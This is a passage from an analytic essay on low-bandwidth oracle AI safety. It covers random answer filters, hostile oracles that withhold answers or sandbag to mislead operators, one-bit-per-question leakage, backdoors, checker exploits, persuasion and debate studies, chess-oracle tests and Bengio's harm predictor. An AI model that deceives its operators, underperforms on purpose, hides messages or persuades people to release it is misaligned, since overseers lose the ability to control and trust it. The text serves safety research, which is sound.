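The operators in the battery example could set *M* to 2²⁵ because they knew the sizes of *S* and *D*, but real operators would know neither. Fischer admitted that he could not say concretely how to choose *M*, but he thought it should be feasible. He expected dangerous answers to be so rare that *M* could be wrong by many orders of magnitude without causing trouble. He suggested estimating |*S*| from similar but easier problems with known solutions.

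The two bounds are equal when *M* is √(|*S*| × |*D*|). Each is then √(|*D*|/|*S*|), so the strength of the guarantee depends on the proportion of good-enough answers that are dangerous. If that proportion is about one in a billion, each kind of failure has a probability of at most about 1 in 32,000. If it is one in a hundred, the best bound the operators can guarantee is 1 in 10. If they believe that *D* has 2¹⁰ members when it has 2³⁰, a filter with *M* = 2²⁵ will let through about 32 dangerous answers, and the oracle can give any of them.

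Fischer also suggested learning how common dangerous outputs are by asking the oracle for some and discarding them. The operators would start with a strict filter and loosen it until the oracle succeeded. But an oracle that wanted them to underestimate the danger could deliberately fail for longer, and they would then choose an *M* that was too small.

Counting answers is also hard because the filter treats every string as a separate answer. If a computer program has 30 places where an extra space makes no difference, it has 2³⁰ versions, each with its own chance of passing. This is harmless if safe and dangerous programs have equally many versions and the operators raise *M* to match. But a dangerous program with ten more of these places than a typical safe one has 1,024 times as many chances to pass. The operators can prevent this by requiring a canonical form, with fixed rules for spacing,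 names and the order of independent steps.

A strict filter also makes the oracle's task harder. With *M* = 2²⁵, an oracle that found good-enough designs by ordinary means and then looked up their numbers would need about 34 million designs before one passed. One reader of Fischer's post pointed out that the filter pushes people towards a stronger system, when they might do better to train the weakest one able to do the job. Fischer liked the suggestion but doubted that anybody could reliably measure a system's strength or a task's difficulty, especially if the system pretended to be weak.

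If the oracle's ability is limited, the operators may not need to remove every dangerous answer, because the few that remain may be too hard for it to find. This works only if the filter doesn't make safe answers harder to find at an even faster rate than dangerous ones, which Fischer had not examined in detail.

### When the oracle withholds its answer

If a strict filter blocks all of an oracle's dangerous answers, the oracle can refuse to answer. In the battery example, the operators might then conclude that the problem was too hard and lower *M* from 2²⁵ to 2¹⁰. On average, one dangerous answer would now pass the filter, and the oracle could offer it as a solution. Fischer warned that retrying with a smaller *M* could be very dangerous for this reason.

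Planning the retries in advance doesn't help much. Suppose the operators decide to try *M* = 2²⁵, then 2²⁰, then 2¹⁵, with a new hash function each time. The chance that a dangerous answer passes at least one of the three filters is at most 1/32,768 + 1/1,024 + 1/32, or about 1 in 31. Nearly all of this risk comes from the last filter, and a patient oracle will hold back its answer until that filter is in use.

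If the operators' figure for |*S*| is right, the chance that the strict filter blocks every good-enough answer is at most 1 in 32,768. A refusal is therefore much more likely to mean that the oracle couldn't find an answer, that it is holding one back, or that the operators overestimated |*S*|. Lowering *M* makes sense in the first and third cases but is dangerous in the second, and the operators can't tell from the refusal which case they are in.

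Even if the operators never lower *M*, the oracle chooses which questions to answer. A reader of Fischer's post observed that this gives it one bit per question, and wondered whether it could conquer the world in a kilobyte or less. Sending a kilobyte would take 8,000 questions. Fischer agreed that this was a risk, and thought it would grow if the oracle could trick people into asking more questions or different ones. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* calls the problem "potentially fatal" for its scheme of checked answers, because an AI could steer a research programme by answering only the questions that lead where it wants to go. The operators could commit beforehand to what they will ask after each success or failure, but if they could plan a research programme in that much detail, they might not need the AI.

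Fischer's main reply was that the operators can build several oracles and compare them. If one solves a problem that another claimed it couldn't, they can scrap or retrain the one that failed. To avoid being caught this way, every oracle would have to predict which questions the others would answer. He acknowledged that a simple rule might be enough, such as never answering questions about one kind of problem. Another reader preferred to give up on any oracle that withheld answers, although the operators would first have to notice.

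### Dangers that come from leaving something out

Gwern's cancer plan with the unchanged default password belongs to what he called sins of omission, because the oracle only leaves out a precaution.

A random filter cannot deal with this kind of danger because it removes safe and dangerous answers in the same proportion. It protects the operators only if there are so few dangerous answers that it removes them all. If 60 percent of good-enough cancer plans have a serious security flaw, about 60 percent of the 32,768 plans left after filtering will too. A larger *M* leaves fewer plans, but each is just as likely to be flawed.

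Fischer mostly accepted the distinction but thought it extremely useful to remove sins of commission, in which the oracle picks an answer for its own purposes. He also restricted the method to goals that people can reach without giving the oracle more freedom. If a large share of good-enough plans involve connecting the oracle to the internet, the operators shouldn't ask for a plan. He thought this limit applied to every method that settles for good-enough answers, including quantilizers.

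That restriction may exclude the questions people would most want to ask. One commenter doubted that dangerous answers would be rare for any task large enough to protect the world from hostile AI, because most such plans involve technology that could also be used to take over. The commenter thought the method looked very useful for less ambitious tasks.

Another reader gave an example in which nobody makes an obvious mistake. Someone gives James Watt, the steam-engine pioneer, a nuclear power station without telling him about radiation. The station works as he asked, but he doesn't know he needs shielding. The reader thought people could reduce this risk by understanding a design before building it, provided nobody had designed it to deceive them.

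The method looks strongest against hidden flaws that take great skill to create. One reader worried that an AI could write software with a backdoor that works only when a particular piece of code combines with an obscure compiler bug and a hardware fault at one exact moment. Fischer answered that such backdoors should be very rare among the valid ways to write the program, so the filter would probably remove them.

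### Answers that a program can check

The filter needs a program that can recognise a good-enough answer, and the best such programs are in mathematics. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) treats existing mathematical software as a primitive oracle for a single subject. A computer algebra system solves equations, finds integrals and simplifies formulas. An interactive theorem prover helps people build a proof in which every step follows from fixed axioms, so a computer can check each step. Such a proof usually takes much more work to write than an ordinary one.

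The difference matters when an answer has hidden conditions. An algebra system might simplify √(*x*²) to *x*, which is wrong if *x* is negative. A theorem prover would not accept the step without a proof that *x* is not negative. Sarma and Hay therefore want researchers to connect the two, so that the algebra system supplies answers and the theorem prover certifies them. They argue that a flaw in a mathematical tool is not inherently dangerous while people use the tool only for mathematics, but that it could be dangerous inside a more general AI, which might exploit the flaw to give people answers they can't easily verify.

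Formal languages also make it easier to remove the oracle's choice. An oracle can write *x*² in endless ways, including (*x* + 1)² − 2*x* − 1, and could send a message by picking one over another. A separate program can expand every formula and sort its terms before anyone reads it, so that all these versions come out the same.

An oracle asked for the first of the shortest proofs could still falsely answer "no", as it could with the dinner host's questions. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* suggests catching such lies with an interactive proof, in which the checker asks the oracle unpredictable questions. In a familiar example, a colour-blind woman wants to know whether two balls have different colours. She holds them behind her back, swaps them or not at random, then shows them again and asks a friend whether she swapped them. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and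 has about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row.

Computer scientists have proved that a checker with secret random numbers can verify the answer to any yes/no question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take extremely long. These questions include whether a shorter proof exists. The operators could therefore extract the first of the shortest proofs one bit at a time, checking every "no" as well as every "yes". The oracle could refuse to take part, but the operators would almost always catch a lie. Nobody knows how much extra work this would take for an AI that had already found the proof, and it might be too much.

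A checker verifies that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement captures what the operators wanted. Suppose they ask for a program that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. They can also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, but the running time of a program that meets both conditions might still vary slightly with the numbers, and so reveal them to anyone who times it.

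The proof also depends on assumptions about the world outside the program, such as that memory never changes by itself. *Safety data sheets for optimization processes* counts it as a strength of formal verification that these assumptions are listed as axioms at the top of the proof. People can then examine the axioms, but the checker takes them as given. The checker is also a program, so a clever enough oracle might find a bug that makes the checker accept a false proof.

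Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, expect machine-generated proofs to become too large for any human to read. They propose that every proof should have at least one version that fits within limited resources and that a verifier can accept. Mathematicians lose something when a proof is unreadable, because a proof is supposed to explain why something is true. But unreadability partly protects the operators of a hostile oracle, since a message that nobody reads can't persuade anyone. If the oracle also wrote a readable version, it could choose the wording, and the operators would have to limit that choice as well.

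Outside mathematics, the checker will usually be less reliable. Fischer wrote that any program could serve as the checker, even a large language model that reads each answer and judges it. The good-enough answers would then include every bad answer that fools the model. If those make up half of *S*, about 16,000 of the 32,768 answers that pass the filter will be bad, and a hostile oracle can choose any of them.

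## Judging which lessons carry over to systems that answer in free text

People mostly ask language models questions for which no program can recognise a good answer, and the models reply in free text. Whether a lesson from the toy model applies to such a system depends on which of the toy model's assumptions the lesson relies on.

### The toy model's assumptions and the systems of 2026

A language model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a reply of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) can take 10¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, so it can carry up to about 3,300 bits. The bound *mp* from the discussion of permitted lists is useless at this size. To keep the highest possible risk below one in a million, the operators would have to show that the average risk was below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁶. Leaving out gibberish hardly helps, because even if grammar and sense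 left only one bit of choice per token, there would be 2²⁰⁰ possible replies.

Developers can still restrict a model to a vetted list of answers when a short answer is enough. For example, a shop could have a model read each customer's complaint and reply only with a number from 1 to 20 to select a prepared letter. That choice takes 4.3 bits, and the argument for permitted lists applies in full, as long as a separate program discards everything else the model writes and the model has no other way to act.

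The toy model also assumes that the AI affects the world only through its answers. Many systems in 2026 search the web, run programs and send messages for their users, so they can do harm without persuading anybody. If a company's assistant can delete shared files, restricting it to yes/no answers does little to prevent harm, because it might delete files while working out its answer.

A system that only writes may still have far more readers than the toy model allows for. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. Advice that harms only one reader in a million would harm about 200 people if 200 million received it.

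Episodes are harder to separate too. A chatbot's input includes the earlier turns of a conversation, and some chatbots store notes about a user between conversations. Text that a model writes may also end up on the web and then in later models' training data. One answer can therefore affect later ones, though a system would exploit this only if its goals extended to later results. Training on one step at a time reduced multi-step cheating in experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. But when developers reward an agent only for finishing a long task, the episode becomes as long as the task.

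Operators often run many copies of a model at once, and they cannot assume the copies are isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages during a test. Copies of one model also share the same training, so they may make matching choices without communicating, as superrational oracles would.

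In the toy model, the oracle's objective is exactly what its reward measures. Developers first train a language model to imitate human writing, then reward it for replies that people or other models rate highly. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that both stages can give a model aims that nobody intended. If he is right, Christiano's objection to arguments based on the reward alone applies to these models.

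This mismatch is partly reassuring, because a present model may not be trying to escape, or may be unable to find a message that would free it. In either case, the rarity of such messages protects its readers. How much it protects them depends on how persuasive these systems are and how well people can check what they write, both of which researchers have measured.

### What an explanation adds to a verdict

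Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) make the closest comparison between a narrow answer and a wide one in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They showed 1,192 Americans 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia, and asked how likely each was to be true. An AI system then gave a verdict, and participants could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason. About half the feedback was deceptive.

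Wrong verdicts increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more when they came with a reason. The deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than the honest ones. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not reliably better protected, but they were less easily convinced when the reason did not logically support the verdict.

GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations, and the researchers selected which ones to use, so the study does not show how persuasive a typical explanation is. At least one of the trivia examples looks mislabelled. Danry and colleagues count "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classify an explanation that the box is orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. Even so, the result for headlines supports the reason for using short lists of answers, which is that an AI that can argue can mislead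 people more than one that can only say "true" or "false".

Hackenburg and colleagues studied much stronger models in longer exchanges. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and had spent about eight hours on paid research.

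The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place. This reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI under limits that made it write like a debater. Its messages averaged 55 words instead of 294, and it took about a minute and a half to reply instead of less than a second. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

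The limited AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unlimited one. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how far they moved opinions, and the number of accurate claims correlated less closely. The people being persuaded could hardly tell which persuaders were giving them false information. These results fit earlier findings, reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), that factual detail mattered more than tailoring a message to its reader or using a larger model.

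For an oracle's operators, this suggests that a word limit reduces persuasion but doesn't prevent it. The coached debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points compared with a neutral conversation, and the limited AI moved them about as much. At ten bits per word, its messages still carried about 550 bits each. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show the effect of each alone.

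In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a professional fundraiser, then chose how much of their £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more.

In the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That would hardly reassure an oracle's operators, because a reader needs to stay persuaded only long enough to release the oracle.

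These figures don't measure the chance that an AI could persuade its operators to release it. The participants were strangers with little at stake, and nobody told them whether they were talking to an AI. Operators who were suspicious of their oracle would be more careful, and releasing it is a far bigger step than changing one's mind about a policy. But there is now strong evidence that an AI can be harder to resist than trained human persuaders, which matters for operators who rely on their own judgement to resist a persuasive text.

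### When arguments help people find the truth

Limiting an oracle to a few possible answers also has a drawback, because a bare "yes" gives the reader nothing to check. If an oracle is as likely to be wrong as right, its verdict alone is worthless, but its argument might contain useful evidence.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. In consultancy, a language model that had read the story argued for an answer and the judge questioned the model. The researchers made the model argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the judge could not infer the right answer from the side it took. In a debate, two models argued for opposite answers. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent with a consultant and 88 percent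 after a debate.

The judges could partly check what they read, because a program marked which quotations came from the story. Making a lone consultant more persuasive lowered the accuracy of AI judges, while making both debaters more persuasive raised it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) used only AI judges but tested nine kinds of task. A consultant that chose which answer to defend was equally convincing to the judge whether its choice was right or wrong. The judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice when an opponent argued back. But if the debaters had no text to quote that was hidden from the judge, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

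These experiments compared judges who saw arguments with judges who had no help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared an answer alone with an answer accompanied by arguments, which matters more for an oracle. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, and a weaker one judged whether each solution was correct. The judge saw the solution by itself, with a defence by the model that wrote it, or with comments from a critic that could agree or disagree.

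When a solution's author defended it, judges were more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. In three of the five pairs of models, adding a critic made judges better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong ones. For example, a critic might point out an input that would make a program fail. The critic's first comment provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

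The critic did not help in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at spotting errors. The judges in these pairs also checked less for themselves once they had a critic's opinion to read. For one judge, the share of correct verdicts that it had checked fell from 67–82 percent to 16–31 percent. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Elasky and colleagues also chose tasks where a program could determine the right answer, but operators would most want a critic's help with tasks where that is impossible.

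Human readers have also had mixed results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which showing people opposing arguments or guiding their research worked no better overall than letting them consult a model freely. Both studies used simple methods and questions with two possible answers.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of them began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of a strong language model raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consulting a single model made no significant difference. Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from about 85 to 90 percent, but seemed to lower that of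 another, Claude Sonnet 4, from 85 to 79 percent.

The human result is encouraging about debate, but not about free text. People read arguments from both sides and chose between two statements, and they did only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The best group method in the study, a weighted vote, was right 65.3 percent of the time, but an operator deciding whether to release an AI would need to be right much more often.

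*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for the reader's mistakes in its guarantee. A person checks a model's claims in rounds, and whoever uses the method must supply upper limits on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these limits are 10 and 5 percent, a false claim survives one round at most 15 percent of the time, and six independent rounds at most about once in 90,000 attempts. But a persuasive system might exploit the same misunderstanding in every round, in which case the rounds would not be independent.

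Together, these experiments suggest that an oracle should give readers arguments when readers can check those arguments against something the oracle does not control, such as a verified quotation, a competent critic or a program they can run. Without such a check, an argument mostly makes readers more likely to agree with the oracle.

### Testing oracles with chess advice

Researchers cannot experiment on a superintelligent oracle, but chess programs are already far better than any human at one narrow task. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy, Armstrong and a colleague, 2021) proposed using such programs to study how people handle advice from a system that is more capable than they are but untrustworthy.

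Before each game, the player gets an oracle at random, either a friendly one that gives advice to help the player win or a hostile one that gives advice to make the player lose. Both oracles are much stronger than the player. The player knows how likely each kind is but not which one it has. Depending on the experiment, the oracle can suggest a single move, several moves, or moves with reasons.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so naming one takes about five bits. The simplest version, in which the oracle only names a move, is therefore low-bandwidth, although the oracle sends about 200 bits over a 40-move game. Researchers could compare this version with those in which the oracle also gives reasons, to find out whether the reasons help the player more than they help a hostile oracle.

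Suppose a player wins 50 percent of its games alone, 90 percent by always obeying a friendly oracle, and 10 percent by always obeying a hostile one. If the oracle has a 40 percent chance of being friendly, always obeying it wins 42 percent of games, so the player does better playing alone. If the player instead follows only the moves it understands, it might win 70 percent of games with a friendly oracle and 45 percent with a hostile one. It would then win 55 percent overall, more than it wins alone, so even an oracle that is probably hostile would be worth consulting.

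Miller and colleagues wanted to find the lowest chance of an oracle being friendly at which a well-trained player would still listen to it. They would consider a threshold of 40 percent worse news for real oracles than a threshold of 20 percent. To see whether advice changes a decision, they suggest making the player choose a move before seeing the advice. The player can then keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggests.

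A player in a hopeless position should take advice from almost anyone, since it will otherwise lose. The researchers would have to exclude such positions, but the operators of a real oracle could also become desperate enough to follow advice they don't trust.

A hostile oracle has to be subtle, because an obviously bad suggestion would reveal that it is hostile. It would do better to steer the game towards positions where the natural-looking move fails several turns later. It could also earn trust with good moves, but too many of them would let the player win without further help. A friendly oracle may have to recommend a weaker move that the player can understand, because the strongest move may look bizarre to a human. A hostile oracle can imitate whatever the friendly one says.

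The first players would have to be machines, because training requires millions of games. People could take over once the oracles existed. Miller and colleagues also suggest having a friendly and a hostile oracle debate in front of the player, and partly testing counterfactual oracles in the same way.

The paper is a proposal without results. Even a successful test would leave out some of what makes real oracles dangerous. A player knows the odds of getting a hostile oracle and can learn from a million lost games, whereas the operator of a real oracle doesn't know the odds and may get only one chance. The game would be most informative about the effect of longer messages, because researchers could vary message length and keep everything else the same.

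### Forecasters that answer with one number

Some AI systems already give answers that could fit on a permitted list. A forecasting system, for example, might estimate the probability that a country will hold an election this year. If it can answer only in whole percentages, it has 101 possible answers, or 6.7 bits. Operators could pass on only this number, discard any reasoning the system wrote, and keep the system from using tools that change anything.

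The toy model's way of rewarding answers also suits forecasting, because the outcomes of most questions eventually become known and operators can use a proper scoring rule. As with a low-bandwidth oracle, operators still have to judge whether publishing each forecast could change the outcome.

A good record is good evidence of a forecaster's skill, but it can't rule out a single harmful lie, so this judgement is still needed. Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 questions and is honest on all but one, where it reports a 5 percent chance of an epidemic when the true chance is 90 percent. Under the quadratic rule, the lie adds 0.72 to its expected penalty on that question, or about 0.0007 to its average over all 1,000. If penalties typically vary by 0.2 from question to question, chance alone would move the average by about 0.006, so nobody would notice the lie in the forecaster's score.

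A system trained only to predict may have no reason to deceive anyone in this way. But operators who want protection from a forecaster with unknown aims should limit which actions people can take based on a single number. For instance, they could require a second source before cancelling an epidemic response.

Readers may also want to know why the forecaster chose its number, but a paragraph of reasons would restore all the bandwidth that limiting the answer to a number had removed. One compromise is to show decision-makers only the number and give the reasons to a separate reviewer, who can check them but not act on them.

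### A predictor that estimates the probability of harm

Bengio has proposed using a predictor as a safety check on other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and a program blocks the action if that probability is too high. The estimate therefore has only two possible effects, allowing the action or blocking it.

A predictor may not know which theory of the world is correct. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an estimate that would be at least as high as the true probability of harm, assuming that one of the theories under consideration is right. Following the majority of theories could miss a danger that only the correct one predicts. Using the highest estimate from any theory would be safe, but a single very bad theory would then be enough to rule out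 every action. They therefore use the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

The predictor begins by giving each theory a prior, which is its probability before any evidence. As data arrive, it updates this to a posterior, the theory's probability given the evidence. It then decides which theories to take seriously:

1. It ranks the theories from most to least probable.
2. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
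3. It takes the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts.

For example, suppose four theories each had a prior of 0.25, and the evidence has changed their probabilities as follows:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | Kept if α = 0.05? | Kept if α = 0.002? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.30 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.09 | 30% | Yes | Yes |
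| D | 0.01 | 90% | No | Yes |

The average prediction, weighted by the posteriors, is about 4 percent, so a program that blocked actions above 5 percent would allow this one. The cautious estimate is 30 percent with α at 0.05 and 90 percent with α at 0.002, so a program using it would block the action in both cases.

The main theorem is that the true probability of harm is never above the cautious estimate, at any time, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that:

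α < δ × (the true theory's prior)

In this example, an α of 0.002 satisfies the condition for δ = 0.01, so the guarantee holds with 99 percent probability. With an α of 0.05, that probability falls to slightly less than 80 percent. The theorem allows the situation to change over time. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent samples from an unchanging source. There, the predictor can use the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm, and its estimate will eventually be high enough. This simpler result does not establish how much data that takes.

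Both results assume that the true theory is among those the predictor considers and has a prior above zero, which is a demanding assumption about the real world. The size of the prior also matters. If it were one in a million, a 95 percent guarantee would require an α below 5 in 100 million. The predictor would then have to take very improbable theories into account, and one of them would probably predict disaster from almost any action.

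Bengio and colleagues found this trade-off in a simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options whose rewards it had to learn, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. With a very small α, the safety check blocked nearly every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α close to 1, the check blocked few actions and the agent often exploded. At intermediate values, the check performed much like one that used the average prediction. The simulation confirms that caution can prevent harm, but not that the more elaborate check works better in practice than the simpler one.

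Small risks also add up. Even a check that used the true probabilities often failed to prevent explosions when it allowed actions with up to a 10 percent chance of harm. Taking 25 actions, each with a 10 percent risk, would lead to an explosion 93 percent of the time. To keep the total risk below 1 percent over 25 actions, each could carry a risk of at most about 0.04 percent. An assistant that takes thousands of actions a day would need a far stricter limit.

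The operators of a low-bandwidth oracle write the list of permitted answers, but here the agent proposes the actions to be checked. A faulty predictor can do little damage if the agent proposes only harmless actions, but if the agent searches for actions that the predictor wrongly considers safe, even a small error may be enough to cause serious harm. Bengio and colleagues list this risk among the problems they have not solved, along with calculating the posteriors efficiently and turning a written description of harm into something the predictor can estimate.

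The predictor also has to distinguish harm from a record of harm. As long as the recording system works, both interpretations fit the data equally well. Cohen and colleagues found the same problem with BoMAI's reward. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both interpretations and counting any tampering with the record as harm. For a small enough α, both are very likely to stay in the set until the record first fails, so the check might prevent the first act of tampering.

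### The objection that users want agents

A predictor can only estimate probabilities, while companies and their customers want systems that complete tasks. Wiblin says this was, at least until recently, the biggest practical objection to Bengio's programme, and Bengio accepts that the world is demanding agents. His short-term answer is to use the predictor to check the agents that companies already have, so that users lose only the actions it blocks.

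Bengio's longer-term answer is to build an agent out of the predictor. A program would list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal without violating a safety goal, and choose actions based on these estimates. He believes this agent can keep the same kind of safety guarantee as the predictor.

However, the predictor's mistakes matter more when a program searches for the best action. Suppose the predictor wrongly gives an excellent rating to one dangerous action in 10,000. A program that considers ten random actions has about a 0.1 percent chance of including such an action. A program that considers 100,000 will almost certainly include at least one, and may choose it for its rating. An honest predictor can still make these mistakes unintentionally, so the agent's safety depends on how the program searches as well as on the predictor's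 honesty.

Wiblin also reports critics' concerns that the method would be less sound in practice than in theory and might arrive too late because other systems are advancing so quickly. He asked why the leading companies were not investing in it if it could produce more capable systems, as Bengio hopes. Bengio answered that the companies were focused on small improvements to stay competitive, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. His organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions.

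The paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues later in 2026 supplied some of that mathematics, under the assumptions about training described earlier. Neither paper's approach protects against people who deliberately use a predictor for harm. For example, a truthful estimate of which weapon is most likely to work would be dangerous because an attacker could rely on it.

### Which lessons transfer

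The toy model's lessons differ in how much they depend on a short list and a perfectly self-interested oracle:

| Lesson | Does it apply to free-text systems? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Count every way the system can affect the world | Yes | Tools and saved notes count as outputs |
| Check whether an answer can influence its own score | Yes | This can happen without superintelligence |
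| Decide beforehand what an answer may lead people to do | Yes | Operators can limit actions even when they cannot list answers |
| Choose from a vetted list | With conditions | A program must enforce the list, and the system must have no other way to act |
| End the reward with the episode | With conditions | Training must produce a system that does not care about later episodes |
| Reward only unread answers | With conditions | A machine must be able to score them without anyone using them |
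| Filter long answers to reduce the remaining choice | With conditions | A program must recognise good answers, and dangerous ones must be rare |
| Bound the risk by the number of answers | No | Free text allows far too many |
| Ignore the system's motives | No | Nobody can vet everything it might write |

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to read patients' records and recommend one of four wards. Each recommendation carries two bits, but if the staff also read the model's summary of each record, the model can influence them through what it emphasises, as in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues.

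The hospital could have a program pass on only the ward number. A nurse would choose a ward before seeing the model's recommendation, as Miller and colleagues' chess player chooses a move, and a doctor would examine the record whenever the nurse and the model disagreed. The hospital would also have to check how it rewards the model. If it scores the model by how often patients stay in the recommended ward, most recommendations will look right because busy staff seldom move anyone.

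This arrangement would not work for a treatment plan, because the doctors need to read the plan to use it. They could still forbid the model from ordering drugs itself, ask a separate critic to look for errors, and test particular claims against the patient's record. These precautions lower the risk but do not set an upper limit on it, and they work only as well as the critic and the doctors can judge the plan.
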